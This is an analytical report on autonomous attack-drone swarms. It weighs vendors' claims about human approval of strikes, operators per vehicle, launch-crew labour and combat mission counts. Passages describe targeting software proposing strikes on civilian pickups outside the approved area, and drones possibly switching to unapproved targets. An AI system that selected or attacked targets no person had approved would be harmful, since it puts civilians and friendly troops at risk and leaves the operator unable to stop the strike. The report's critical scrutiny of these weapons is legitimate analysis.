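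The trial has limits as evidence. The armoured engineering vehicle that the drone attacked isn't one of Scaleout's three listed types. It may have stood in for one of them, as old vehicles often do on ranges, but the accounts don't explain the mismatch. Heavy fog gave the recognition models trouble, and Scaleout doesn't report how often they were wrong. Scaleout's article opens with a drone that has no network connection, whereas InternetUA says the testers kept a link throughout. Both can be true if the drone made its choices on board without using the link. In that case the trial demonstrated onboard target selection but didn't test what happens when jamming cuts the operator off. A press release from BAE Systems Bofors, which hosted the event, didn't mention the strike.

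Weapons could choose their own targets before the Swedish trial. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radars whose positions nobody knew at launch. The task in the Swedish trial was harder because the Harpy can identify a radar by its distinctive signal, while a system using a camera has to distinguish military trucks from civilian ones by their appearance.

### Approval in advance

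Swarmer says its software makes no decision that a human hasn't authorized beforehand. That would be true if an operator saw a trench in the reconnaissance video and ordered an attack on it. It would also be true if the operator gave the drones a zone and permission to engage whatever soldiers they found, which would authorize the software to attack every trench in the zone.

It would also be true of the Swedish drone, which chose a vehicle using a formula and an area that people had approved. Almost any software could meet this standard if someone wrote a broad enough order, because the standard rules out only a drone that breaks its instructions.

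Swarmer's design helps keep the software within an order, because its learned modules choose only among options that the rules allow. But a customer who wants to know how much the operator decides has to ask to see the order. If it names a trench, a time limit and a maximum number of attacks, the drones decide little more than which one goes first, but if it gives only a zone, they also choose the target.

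Reports on Swarmer's missions differ on what kind of order the operator gives. In both versions, the approval also covers any repeat attacks the drones decide to make, unless the operator aborts.

### Does approval keep a person in control?

Vendors' statements about human approval imply that a human chose the target, that nothing relevant has changed since, that the software hits what the human chose, and that the human could have stopped the strike. If all four are true, the operator controls the strike about as well as a pilot would. If any is false, the drone may do something the operator wouldn't have wanted, even though the operator did approve the strike.

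In Maryland, a human plainly chose the target. That is less clear when software proposes targets, because the person may agree out of habit or haste. The best evidence on this comes from a June 2026 trial in Swarm Forge, the Pentagon's competition for drone swarms. Drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and some proposed attacks on white civilian Chevrolet pickups, according to InternetUA's translation of the Bloomberg report. The human commanders rejected these proposals. The Pentagon official who described the trial didn't name the companies, but thought the software had fallen back on earlier training to identify white Toyota Hilux pickups in the desert.

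Vendors can fairly cite this trial as a case in which human approval worked, but the mistake was easy to catch because the pickups were white, civilian and parked outside the area of operations. A commander has much less information to judge by when a failing link sends a picture of a truck under trees inside the area. The trial also reveals a problem with approval by area, since the boundary didn't stop the software from proposing targets beyond it. A separate check might have blocked the attack later, but an army that approves a kind of target in advance has to be sure such a check exists, because no commander will be there to refuse the strike.

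The vendors defend that kind of approval by saying that a person chose the limits. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) argues that people give an autonomous system permission to operate within a clear boundary. But its own example is stricter. A team of drones finds a target, plans the safest route, picks the best drone for the strike and then stops for a person to make the next decision. The drone in Karlskoga, which InternetUA describes as BAE Systems' ALMA, went through the same steps but didn't stop for a person's decision.

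The premise that nothing has changed depends mostly on flight time. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the 200 metres in Maryland in ten seconds. A module like NORDA's Underdog can take over from 2,000 metres, a distance that takes 100 seconds at the same speed. A truck at 30 kilometres per hour drives about 80 metres in ten seconds and more than 800 in 100 seconds. Terminal guidance can follow the truck, but it doesn't register what the truck is driving toward. If the truck stops among friendly soldiers, the tracker still follows the same patch of the image.

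Vendors can answer that a late approval leaves little time for anything to change. In the last round of Shield AI's Hornet trials, for example, the drone began its dive only on the operator's command. This answer works only while the link reaches the drone near the target, where jamming is usually worst. It doesn't apply to a mission approved in advance. If an operator permits attacks in a zone and friendly troops enter a trench there 20 minutes later, the drones are still acting on an approval given before the troops arrived.

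Demonstrations in easy conditions support the vendors' claim that their software hits the target the operator chose. Five drones hit a tank in a field, and three hit inflatable targets. The higher success rates that CSIS reported from Ukraine also support the claim. Vendors can therefore say that software keeps to the operator's choice better than a person does when the video signal is breaking up.

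At the rate CSIS reported, 20 to 30 of every 100 attacks still fail, but the rate doesn't separate drones that crashed in a field from drones that switched to another vehicle. The difference matters because a crash wastes a drone, while a switch means the software attacked something no one had approved. If units judge success by whether the drone hit an enemy vehicle, a switch from one enemy truck to the next could count as a hit. Testers could measure how often drones switch by placing two identical vehicles side by side, marking one as the target, and counting hits on the other. None of the published accounts of Nemyx mentions such a test.

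The last premise is that a human could have stopped the strike. For that to be true, the operator has to notice a problem, decide to abort and press the control during the dive, and the command has to reach the drone in time for it to turn away. This is possible in ten seconds, but an operator who has just sent five drones at five points may not be watching the one that goes wrong. In Swarmer's missions, the operator could at one stage transmit only once a minute, so an abort command might have had to wait longer than the whole dive. At Borysivka, the Bumblebee lost its connection during the dive and still hit the building, as the crew wanted, but the crew could no longer have called off the strike.

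In its Munich statement, Auterion says live video and mission data give operators "full situational awareness and positive control". Neither that statement nor the launch announcement describes an abort command. The Swedish testers had both a link and a pilot ready to use it, so they probably did have control in that trial. But vendors also advertise that these products work when jamming has cut the link, and an operator can't stop a drone that no longer receives commands.

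The crew's rule for a lost link therefore also has to cover the time after the operator approves a strike. If the drone breaks off when the link fails, the enemy can defeat the attack with a jammer, but if it carries on, the operator can no longer cancel the strike. An army can limit the consequences by making approvals expire after a few minutes, or by letting the drone continue alone only if it already had the marked target in view.

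These settings will matter more as one approval releases more drones. Meier told Biggs (2026), in *Auterion conducts live fire swarm drone strike test*, that Auterion is building a command system that would let a commander "really mass fire" from launchers already in position, coordination that "right now does not exist". With such a system, a commander who changed their mind would have to reach every drone in the air, when some could be seconds from impact and others had just taken off.

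## How many vehicles one person can run

Vendors often quote the operator ratio, which is the number of vehicles one person at the controls commands, so higher is better. The crew ratio is the number of people a mission needs, including planners and launch teams, divided by the number of vehicles, so lower is better. An army short of soldiers needs to know the crew ratio because it has to find and train everyone on the mission, not just the operator.

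Software companies have reason to prefer the operator ratio. They can put more drones on one screen by improving their own product, but the work of charging batteries and fitting bombs depends on the aircraft and the customer's unit. The operator ratio also makes better advertising, because it can rise as long as the software can handle more drones, while the crew ratio is limited by the labour each drone needs on the ground.

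### Claims and reported practice

In 2023, Anduril claimed that one person could command hundreds of vehicles. Swarmer's prospectus also gives a figure of hundreds, with a target of thousands. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* quotes the company's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, as saying in an autumn 2025 interview that one operator could potentially control 20 drones or more. He added that the numbers in practice were lower because Swarmer was only beginning to integrate its software with partners at scale.

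| Who or what | Vehicles under one operator | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|
| Swarmer's prospectus | Hundreds, with a target of thousands | Announced |
| Anduril, 2023 | Hundreds | Announced |
| Kupriienko, 2025 | 20 or more, in principle | Announced |
| Auterion's tank attack in Maryland | 5 | Demonstrated |
| Auterion's test at Camp Blanding | 3 | Demonstrated |
| Lasar's Group bombers | Up to 5, with a pilot for each strike | Reported in combat |
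| Swarmer's combat missions | Usually 3, at most 8 | Reported in combat |

The largest group reported from combat is less than half the size Kupriienko thought possible and a small fraction of the size the companies advertise. The rows also describe different kinds of work, since a Lasar's Group pilot commands the bombers one at a time.

Counting vehicles can also overstate how much gets done. Sam Bendett, an analyst at the research organization CNA, says in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* that ground robots often need an aircraft overhead to guide them to a target. An operator with five robots and five such aircraft would have an operator ratio of ten, but only five would be doing the job the commander wanted done.

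### From nine people to three

Swarmer's software reportedly cuts the people needed for a mission from nine to three. Defense One lists the three as a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator, and an officer who spoke to the Wall Street Journal gave the same totals. On a mission with the usual three drones, one operator runs all three, but the crew still amounts to one person per drone, down from three.

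None of the three people listed has the job of preparing the drones. They may do it alongside their other work, or uncounted soldiers may do it. Kupriienko told Euromaidan Press that every drone needs a team to carry, prepare and check it, and that this limits the size of a group more than the software does.

The effect is easiest to see in larger groups. In the table below, the third column assumes that the same three people can handle everything. The fourth assumes that each drone also needs two people to launch it, an invented number, and that all the drones have to take off together.

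| Drones | Operator ratio | People per drone if the crew stays at three | People per drone with two launch hands each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 (9 people) |
| 8 | 8 | 0.4 | 2.4 (19 people) |
| 25 | 25 | 0.1 | 2.1 (53 people) |
| 100 | 100 | 0.03 | 2.0 (203 people) |

If three people can run eight drones, that saves many operators, but the group still takes 19 people once launch hands are counted. Raising the number of drones per operator from three to 100, a 33-fold increase, reduces the total number of people per drone by only a third.

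Counting the people who launch the vehicles would also change the nine-to-three figure. If both totals leave out six of them, the old mission took 15 people and the new one takes nine. The software would still have cut the crew by six, but that is a reduction of two-fifths instead of two-thirds.

A unit needs fewer people to prepare drones for launch if it has more time. One pair could prepare all eight drones in turn, which brings the total to five people, or about 0.6 per drone. But at ten minutes per drone, the pair would need 80 minutes, and the first drone would have to wait on the ground for 70 minutes. If it took off at once, it might have to turn back with a low battery before the last one was ready. The delay may not matter for a planned attack on a bridge, but it matters a lot if infantry are already crossing a field.

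### How long a vehicle can be left alone

The operator's attention sets another limit. Researchers who study how people control robots estimate it with a simple formula called fan-out:

Vehicles per operator = (time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ attention time it needs) + 1

After helping one vehicle, the operator can attend to others until the first needs help again. Dividing that interval by the time each vehicle needs from the operator gives the number of other vehicles the operator can handle. Adding one for the first vehicle gives the total.

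Suppose unarmed drones are searching a wood. Each can fly for nine minutes before the operator has to look at its pictures and perhaps give it a new area, which takes one minute. The formula gives 9 ÷ 1 + 1, or ten drones.

Now suppose the drones are armed and the operator has to approve every strike. Each drone flies for four minutes before it proposes a target, and the operator spends two minutes looking at the picture, checking the map for friendly troops and deciding. One operator can then run 4 ÷ 2 + 1, or three, drones. The software may fly the aircraft equally well in both cases, but the approvals cut the number of drones one operator can run by more than two-thirds.

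An operator could run more armed drones by deciding faster. With 15 seconds per decision, the formula gives 17 drones. To run 100, the operator would have to examine and approve each target in about 2.4 seconds, which is hardly enough time to tell a military truck from a civilian one.

The other way to raise the number is to approve more with each decision, as Auterion's operator did in Maryland by releasing five drones at once. Similarly, an operator can give one order to a swarm and treat the whole group as one vehicle. If the operator could handle three groups of eight, the operator ratio would be 24. A claim that one person can command 100 attack drones is hard to judge without knowing what that person approves. The claim is barely credible if they approve each target separately, but much easier to believe if they approve attacks on any launcher in an area, which leaves them much less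 to decide.

The formula also assumes that the drones need attention at evenly spaced times, but a coordinated attack is supposed to bring them to their targets together. If three drones need approval at the same moment and each decision takes two minutes, the third waits four minutes. With ten drones, the last waits 18 minutes, probably circling near the enemy while its battery runs down.

Lasar's Group flies bombers that can be left alone for about 50 minutes of each round trip. If lining up a strike takes five minutes, then by the formula one pilot could handle 11 bombers, but the unit assigns each pilot at most five. Some of the difference may come from a shortage of bombers or of people to load them. But a pilot also needs spare time in case two bombers arrive together or one gets into trouble, so the formula is better as an upper limit than as a forecast.

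### Does the software multiply a force?

The usual argument for having one operator run many vehicles is that it multiplies an army's strength. In his guest commentary for RUSI, Drake says that forces now grow in proportion to their troops or platforms, and that autonomy and better networks would let them grow faster. This works only if the number of pilots limits how many drones are in use, the software removes the need to pilot them, and nothing else becomes the new limit.

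There is good evidence that a shortage of pilots, who take months to train, limits the use of small drones in Ukraine. Drake adds that drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks to stay ahead of enemy countermeasures, and that each update may require more training. An army with one operator for every eight drones would have far fewer people to retrain than an army with one pilot for each drone.

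According to Drake, older types of larger drone can need up to 150 to 200 people each for sustained operations, counting maintenance, pilot and targeting crews. Maintenance and targeting clearly take up much of that total, so software that replaced every pilot would still leave a large crew. If 20 of 180 people were pilots (the 20 is hypothetical), 160 would remain. Drake's figures include the several crews needed to keep a drone flying over a long period, so they can't be compared directly with Swarmer's three people for one mission.

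The software removes some of the piloting. Kupriienko says a school leaver can master Swarmer's system in half an hour, while an experienced pilot takes a few hours because pilots ask more "what if" questions. Even if the seller's estimate is too optimistic, that is far less than the three months FPV training takes. But half an hour is only enough to learn the controls. Drake also wants operators to learn to set objectives, manage risk and intervene at critical moments, which takes longer.

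Units that use Swarmer's software only for the journey also still need trained pilots for the attack.

The last premise is the weakest, and Kupriienko's own remark about physical preparation contradicts it. Once the software solves the shortage of pilots, a unit can still run short of people to prepare the drones.

In a hypothetical unit of 12 people, each drone flies for 40 minutes and takes two people ten minutes to prepare. With one pilot per drone, each flight takes 40 person-minutes of piloting and 20 of preparation, or 60 in total. If everyone can do either job, the unit can manage 12 flights an hour. If software lets one operator command eight drones at once, piloting falls to five person-minutes per flight, the total falls to 25, and the unit can manage almost 29 flights an hour.

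That is 2.4 times as many flights from the same people, a useful gain but much less than the eightfold increase you would expect from the operator ratio. Even with no operators, the unit couldn't manage more than 36 flights an hour, because the launch work would take up everybody's time. To do better, it would have to make the drones quicker to prepare. Loading them into launchers in advance would help in an emergency, but people would still have to spend time loading them.

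The work on the ground also weakens another of Drake's arguments, that small teams can control many vehicles from protected positions and so expose fewer people to the enemy. This is true of the operators, who can sit in a cellar some distance away. But the launch teams have to be where the drones take off, and they must make more trips if the unit flies more drones.

### Ten attack drones under one operator

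Buyers are nevertheless paying for systems that let one operator run more vehicles. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $55 billion on drones and autonomy in fiscal 2027, according to Breaking Defense (2026). One of its projects involves LUCAS, a long-range attack drone about three metres long that the American company SpektreWorks copied from the Iranian Shahed-136. US forces have used LUCAS in combat, but without Hivemind.

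In May 2026, the Pentagon's research and engineering office chose Shield AI to install Hivemind on the LUCAS drone. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Tapped to Bring Hivemind to LUCAS Drone Program* reports that the work was to end in a fall 2026 demonstration, in which one operator would control ten or more drones. Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, hoped to begin flight tests in July, according to Newdick (2026) in *U.S. Military’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability*.

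As of early December, there appears to be no public report that the demonstration took place, so one operator commanding ten LUCAS drones remains "announced". The October formation flight that Stassis reported isn't evidence of this capability, because Hivemind was flying Collaborative Combat Aircraft rather than LUCAS drones. Even a successful demonstration wouldn't guarantee that units receive the software, since the contract includes no commitment to adopt it and Tseng said the decision was up to the government.

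Army Recognition calls "operator economy" the most concrete gain from the project and argues that one operator per swarm would reduce the manpower needed at the launch unit. This is doubtful, because LUCAS drones in an ordinary salvo fly preplanned routes and have no pilots to replace. The unit needs people mainly to plan those routes and to move, prepare and launch the drones. Hivemind could reduce the planning, but the unit would still need people to handle the drones.

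Tseng makes a stronger argument about the number of drones needed per target. If it takes ten drones at $35,000 each to destroy something, the attack costs $350,000. If one is enough, the same ten drones can destroy ten targets. Using fewer drones per target also saves launch work. If two people need ten minutes to prepare each drone, preparing ten drones for one target takes 200 person-minutes, while preparing one takes 20. Better accuracy could save a launch unit more labour than any increase in the operator ratio.

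How much it would save depends on the hit rate. Tseng told Newdick that attack drones with Shield AI's software in Ukraine had gone from one hit in ten attempts to ten in ten. This is the seller's account, and a perfect record in a war is hard to believe without a count of the flights. CSIS's figure of 70 to 80 per cent for autonomous navigation is more plausible. At 75 per cent, a unit would need about 1.3 drones per hit, compared with ten at the earlier rate. The software is a fairly small part of the cost, at least in Ukraine, where Tseng put it at about $1,000 of an $8,000 drone.

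How hard it is to command ten LUCAS drones will depend largely on when the operator approves the strikes. Tseng, quoted by Newdick, compares the human decision to strike to launching a cruise missile, after which the software helps ensure the attack goes ahead as decided. If the operator approves ten fixed targets before launch, the drones may need hardly any attention in flight, and under the fan-out formula one operator could run far more than ten.

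Army Recognition describes a more demanding attack in which some drones act as decoys, others attack the radars that switch on in response, and a third wave attacks the missile launchers or command vehicles. Nobody can list all those targets before launch, so the operator would have to approve them as they appeared or give the swarm permission in advance to attack any radar in the area. Approving targets one by one would require a link over hundreds of kilometres. Some LUCAS drones already carry small satellite terminals, and Newdick explains that a few of these could relay messages for the whole swarm. The operator would still have to handle simultaneous requests, so ten drones that find their own targets would be a much better test of how many drones one person can run than ten drones with coordinates loaded on the ground.

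Inside Unmanned Systems reports that Tseng expects swarms of 20 to 100 to be normal on the battlefield within five years. Those swarms would be larger than Swarmer's groups of three to eight but smaller than the hundreds that other vendors have advertised.

### Giving orders in plain English

The Pentagon is also trying to make giving orders faster. In January 2026, it offered up to $100 million in prizes for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let one person direct a mixed fleet of air, ground and sea vehicles by voice, text or touch. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) says the software should work with vehicles from any manufacturer. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, one of the sponsors. He wanted people to command in ordinary language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors."

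According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), the instructions to companies require software that understands orders such as putting five craft in a particular formation, or holding position and saving battery unless a threat crosses a given line. The software must turn the order into a detailed plan for several vehicles and change the plan as new information comes in, without asking the operator what to do. Lattice already does part of this, according to Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*, and Hivemind could support an orchestrator that divides an order among vehicles.

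In the search example, the operator spent one minute on each drone. If spoken orders and automatic summaries reduced that to 20 seconds, the fan-out formula would give 28 drones instead of ten. The benefit is much smaller when the operator approves each strike, because most of the time goes on deciding what to order. Suppose 20 of the 120 seconds go on menus and speech reduces that to five. The operator still needs 100 seconds to study the picture and the map, so the formula still allows only three whole drones.

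The instructions also require the software to work when communications come and go, and to show operators which vehicles they can reach, "preventing false assumptions of control." This should affect how the Pentagon counts the vehicles one person controls. An operator with ten vehicles on the screen commands only six if the other four have lost their links.

The challenge proceeds in stages called sprints, and a company that fails one can't enter the next. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon planned to start the first sprint within ten days of choosing the companies and to hold the rest over about six months. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon said it had "advanced" the programme and would release the results when the challenge was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).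 The report doesn't include the names of any companies that passed a sprint or the number of vehicles that one operator had managed to control.

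## What the combat record shows

Swarmer claims by far the most use in war of any company that sells task-level control. In May 2026 its president, Alex Fink, told investors that nearly 50 Ukrainian military units had flown more than 100,000 combat missions with its software since April 2024 (call transcript in MarketBeat, *Swarmer Q1 2026 Earnings Report*, 2026). The company's wording covers much more than swarm attacks, although an investor could easily take the figure to mean 100,000 of them.

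### What Swarmer counts

The prospectus counts missions by drones "equipped with" Swarmer's operating system, flown with varying degrees of autonomy depending on what each customer wanted. The operating system is the lowest of the product's three layers. Fink told investors that on its own it provides encryption, secure messages between drones and video that several people can watch, but "does not include any autonomy." The prospectus's wording would therefore include a flight in which a pilot steered the drone by hand from launch to bomb release.

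Swarmer may count this way simply because the operating system runs on every drone that carries any of its products, which probably makes it the easiest thing to count across all customers. Earlier customers may also have bought the operating system together with the autonomy software, in which case many of the flights would have used both. Still, the total is at best an upper limit on the number of swarm missions. It is also unclear from the wording whether three drones attacking one trench count as one mission or three.

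Swarmer's reported mission total rose quickly and then stopped changing. In September 2025, SAN reported more than 10,000 missions, but that number was probably old, since Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One the same month that the total was over 70,000. The February 2026 filing that Quartr summarised put the total above 100,000, and Swarmer (2026) repeated "more than 100,000" at the start of its third-quarter results in November.

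| Date | Missions claimed | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | More than 70,000 | Kupriienko, to Defense One |
| February 2026 | Over 100,000 | The company's filing, via Quartr |
| May 2026 | More than 100,000 | Fink, on the investor call |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 | Fink and Westlake |
| November 2026 | More than 100,000 | Swarmer |

Units carried out 70,000 missions between April 2024 and September 2025, or about 4,000 a month. The next 30,000 took about five months, or 6,000 a month. If either rate had continued, the total in November 2026 would have been roughly 135,000 to 150,000.

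Swarmer may be repeating "more than 100,000" because its lawyers have approved that round number, which would still be accurate if the total were 150,000. But a fall in use would also explain the repeated figure, and Swarmer has given investors two reasons to suspect a fall. It expects no more revenue from the Ukrainian customer that was historically its largest, and Fink said that some of the older types of drone behind its early sales had become less relevant.

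The company also gives two starting dates. Its MarketBeat profile says the product has been in continuous combat use since 2023, while Fink dates the first combat mission to April 2024. Both could be right if drones carried the operating system in 2023 and the first autonomous mission came later. But Swarmer gives the same mission total for both periods, which is possible only if there were few missions before April 2024. That seems likely enough, since Swarmer was still demonstrating the product at a proving ground that month.

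### What the missions were

On the May call, Michael Latimore, an analyst at Northland Capital Markets, asked how many drones flew on each mission and whether the missions were strikes or surveillance. Fink described the product's history but did not break down the total.

The first missions were fairly simple, Fink said, such as reconnaissance or minelaying with several drones. Bombing came next. In many of the early attacks, the software flew the drones to the target area, a pilot took over to release the bombs, and the software flew the drones back. Later, reconnaissance drones sent video to an operator, who marked targets on a screen, and the software decided which attack drone took which target. Fink said the drones made that choice on the spot because they had better information there about which of them was most likely to hit.

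He said that units now mainly fly this last kind. If so, most current missions involve a real division of work, and the operator marks each target before an attack, much as Kupriienko described. Groups began with three drones and grew to "somewhere between eight and 10". A Ukrainian officer had reported eight, so only the vendor's account supports groups of nine or ten.

However, Fink was describing missions in May 2026, after the total had passed 100,000. He did not say how many of those had been semi-autonomous, and the early missions could easily make up most of them.

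The only count from a user comes from the officer, who told the Wall Street Journal in September 2025 that his unit had used the technology more than a hundred times, according to an extract from the report on Slashdot. If all of the nearly 50 units had used it about as often, the total would be around 5,000 uses. Counting each of the three drones in a typical group as a separate mission would raise that to around 15,000, less than a quarter of the 70,000 that Kupriienko gave Defense One that month.

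Other units may have started earlier or flown much more, so a single unit is a poor basis for an average. The two men may also have been counting different things. The officer was talking about groups of drones that work out an attack between themselves, while the company counts any flight with its operating system. The second explanation fits the prospectus's wording well, though nothing published rules out the first. If the second is correct, the number of swarm missions is more likely in the thousands than near 100,000.

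### What Swarmer's revenue can show

Swarmer earned $329,410 in 2024 and $309,920 in 2025, with nearly all of the 2025 revenue coming from one customer. Together, these are small sums for software used in 100,000 missions, about $6 per mission. Swarmer mainly licenses its software to drone manufacturers, and one manufacturer can supply many units, so a single customer could account for most of the revenue even with nearly 50 military units using the software.

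Revenue doesn't show how many missions the software has flown. Swarmer charges per drone rather than per flight, so a bomber that survives 200 missions brings in no more than one that crashes on its first. The company typically records licence revenue when a customer activates the software and spreads part of it over the support period, so its accounts can lag behind the software's use in combat. A start-up earns nothing from software it gives to units free so that they will test it in combat.

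Swarmer's revenue can give a rough idea of how many drones had paid licences for its software. In May 2026 the company announced a $2.86 million contract with Meta Bureau, a drone manufacturer in Kyiv. An analyst on the call said the contract covered 16,000 licences, which is about $180 per drone. At the same price, Swarmer's combined revenue from 2024 and 2025 would have covered about 3,600 drones, which would have had to fly an average of about 28 missions each to reach 100,000 missions.

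A heavy bomber drone could fly that many missions because it returns after each attack, but an FPV drone explodes on its target. Swarmer's early customers did fly fairly large drones, but Fink also said that licences for low-volume types have to cost more. At $1,000 per licence, the same revenue would cover only about 640 drones flying some 156 missions each, which is a lot for aircraft under fire. The accounts therefore don't disprove the total, but the two are easiest to reconcile if licences were cheap or many of the drones carried software that nobody had paid for.

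Revenue is better evidence of demand. It fell to $20,325 in the first quarter of 2026, from $110,704 a year earlier. It recovered to $216,413 in the second quarter, compared with $138,206 a year earlier, according to Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Revenue for the half-year was slightly lower than in 2025. Fink argues that revenue lags adoption because defence customers take a long time to buy. The Meta Bureau contract lends him some support, since it is worth more than four times the combined revenue of 2024 and 2025.

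The contract also gives some evidence of what customers want. Meta Bureau chose the full autonomy software for only some of its drones and the basic operating system for the rest. It can upgrade those for up to $10.4 million, or at least $650 per drone, and Fink expects it to do so once the soldiers using the drones have seen the autonomy work. So in May 2026, after a reported 100,000 missions, a Ukrainian manufacturer was still waiting for its users to be convinced. If Swarmer keeps counting missions as it has, every flight by a drone with only the operating system will add to its total.

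### Shield AI's single aircraft

Shield AI claims far fewer missions. The company said its V-BAT reconnaissance drones had flown more than 35 missions in Ukraine in 2025 and identified more than 200 Russian targets, or nearly six per mission (Mathews, 2025, *Shield AI took its drones from the 'Batcave' to the battlefield*).

Ranking the products by number of missions, 35 against 100,000, would be misleading, because a V-BAT costs about $1 million and can stay in the air for 13 hours. In April 2025, over two days, one V-BAT flew about 80 kilometres into Russian-held territory south of Zaporizhzhia to find two headquarters and barracks from which Russian pilots were controlling FPV drones. Ukrainian forces then destroyed the sites. One success like this could matter more than a great many trench attacks.

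Interpreting V-BAT's record also requires knowing which software was on board. The first V-BATs that Shield AI sent to Ukraine did not carry Hivemind and could not cope with jamming of their radio links and satellite navigation. The company's engineers took about eight months to add it. In the summer of 2024, the new version was tested for two days against seven jammers. It then flew a 60-mile mission in jammed airspace, found a Russian surface-to-air missile system and alerted the Ukrainians, who hit it with a rocket. Mathews reviewed Ukrainian documents that describe both the two-day test and the mission as successful.

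The missile-system flight is the best-supported combat use of Hivemind because those documents come from the customer. Shield AI is the only source for the mission and target totals, and for the claim that Hivemind flies one-way attack drones in Ukraine.

In the missile-system flight, the software kept the aircraft on its mission without reliable signals, and people decided what to do about the target and fired the rocket. Shield AI eventually sent 16 V-BATs to Ukraine, enough to try splitting a search between aircraft, but in the reported missions, no two V-BATs divided an area and none took over from another.

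An older Shield AI product delegated more to software in one respect. Nova, a discontinued quadcopter that ran Hivemind, could enter and explore a building without remote control, so soldiers could learn what was inside before going in. Israeli forces used it in October 2023 to explore Hamas's tunnels under Gaza. Radio signals fade quickly underground, so a drone that can carry out an order to search a tunnel is much more useful there than one that needs a pilot. This is a fairly clear case of task-level control in war, but again with a single aircraft, and Mathews doesn't report the number of flights or what the drones found.

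Hivemind had not been used in combat on other manufacturers' aircraft by the end of 2025. Mathews describes the work on those aircraft as demonstrations that brought in little revenue.

### Guidance kits and strike drones

Auterion's combat record, like Shield AI's, consists of drones working individually. Auterion reports 30,000 Skynode kits shipped to Ukraine and 6,000 autonomous strikes, so if each strike used up one kit, at most one kit in five had made an autonomous strike. The others may still be in storage, or may have crashed, been jammed, or gone to pilots who preferred to steer by hand. Even accurate delivery figures are therefore a poor measure of use.

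NORDA Dynamics makes a module called Underdog that does a similar job, and the figure given for its use is even larger. Fink, now one of NORDA's business partners, told investors that NORDA's terminal guidance software had been used on more than 60,000 drones. If these figures are even roughly right, software that helps a single drone follow a target is far more common at the front than software that divides a task among several drones.

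Auterion's swarm software, Nemyx, was meant to reach Ukraine on a new line of drones. Rozouvan reported in April 2026 that a joint venture with the Ukrainian company Airlogix would build several thousand a year near Munich, in two shapes, and that current production was planned only for Ukraine. This could quickly give many soldiers access to Nemyx. However, drones that can run swarm software don't necessarily fly in swarms, as Swarmer's mission count shows, and the Auterion-equipped drones Bloomberg described in August operated individually.

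Anduril's best-known weapon in Ukraine is Altius, a tube-launched drone that can carry a warhead. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that soldiers of Ukraine's security service, the SBU, found that the drones crashed and missed their targets, and that the SBU stopped using them in 2024. Anduril replied that it tests constantly, fails often and improves its products as a result.

Altius gets the highest evidence grade for combat use because someone other than the vendor reported it, even though the report described failure. The grade measures only how well the use is established, so a buyer has to assess separately whether the weapon worked. The crashes also provide little evidence about Lattice, since a bad motor or a jammed radio can bring down a drone whatever software assigned its task.

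Anduril also sent Ghost, a small uncrewed reconnaissance helicopter, to Ukraine early in the war. It later said it had based an improved model, Ghost-X, partly on what it learned there. As with Altius, there appears to be no public account of several Ghosts sharing a task in combat.

The German company Helsing sells a strike drone called HX-2 and software called Altra, which it says lets one person control several HX-2s as a swarm. In February 2025 it announced that it would build 6,000 HX-2s for Ukraine, following an order for 4,000 of an earlier drone, the HF-1. Fink and Westlake list Altra with Nemyx and Swarmer's own software as products for coordinated autonomous systems. A competitor's mention is reasonable evidence that Altra is a serious product, but not that it has been used in battle. The evidence on HX-2 swarms in combat is still limited to an announcement.

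### LUCAS and the swarm over Gaza

American forces used LUCAS attack drones in combat without Hivemind, so those attacks aren't part of Shield AI's combat record. On the available evidence, they were salvos rather than coordinated attacks. The drones could in principle have coordinated through other software, particularly since some carried satellite terminals, but there appears to be no public report of one LUCAS taking over another's target or changing its plan after another was lost.

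The earliest claim that a swarm fought in a war concerns Israel's operations in Gaza in May 2021. New Scientist reported that summer that the Israeli army had used a group of small drones to locate, identify and attack Hamas fighters, and called this the first use of a drone swarm in combat. Israeli newspapers reported that a special company of paratroopers had flown more than 30 such missions.

If those reports are accurate, the Israeli missions came about three years before Swarmer's first. The reports rely on an army's account rather than that of a company with a product to sell, although an army may have its own reasons to advertise a new weapon. The paratroopers certainly used groups of drones, and the drones may well have shared information. But the reports don't explain how the drones divided the work or what the others did when one was lost, so it is unclear whether they reassigned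 tasks among themselves.

### Are swarms in real use?

Published accounts of drone swarm use in Ukraine seem to contradict one another. In September 2025, The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations* reported that Ukraine "routinely" deploys swarms and that analysts saw this as the first consistent use of the technology in combat. In July 2026, Robert Tollast, a research fellow in land warfare, wrote in a RUSI commentary that swarms had not been used "on any meaningful scale". That same month, Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's electronic warfare chief, told Janes that swarming software was not yet combat proven.

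The press accounts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because The Decoder, Ukrainska Pravda, SAN and others all drew on the Wall Street Journal's report. These articles mostly cover one officer and one company. Kryzhanivska noticed within days that specialist outlets were describing the same technology differently, some as still in testing or as isolated cases, others as in "regular use". The officer said it had been used "more than a hundred times", which an editor could fairly describe as either "isolated" or "routine".

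Swarmer's side is also inconsistent. According to the line above Fink and Westlake's article, Ukraine "already uses drone swarm systems", but in the text they write that Ukraine is "already developing this model in combat." The second phrase is closer to what Tollast found.

Swarmer's and Pavlenko's accounts differ mostly because they define a swarm attack differently. Pavlenko's definition excludes strikes that involve an operator. According to Fink, an operator marks the targets in Swarmer's missions, so even 100,000 such missions would include no swarm attacks by Pavlenko's definition.

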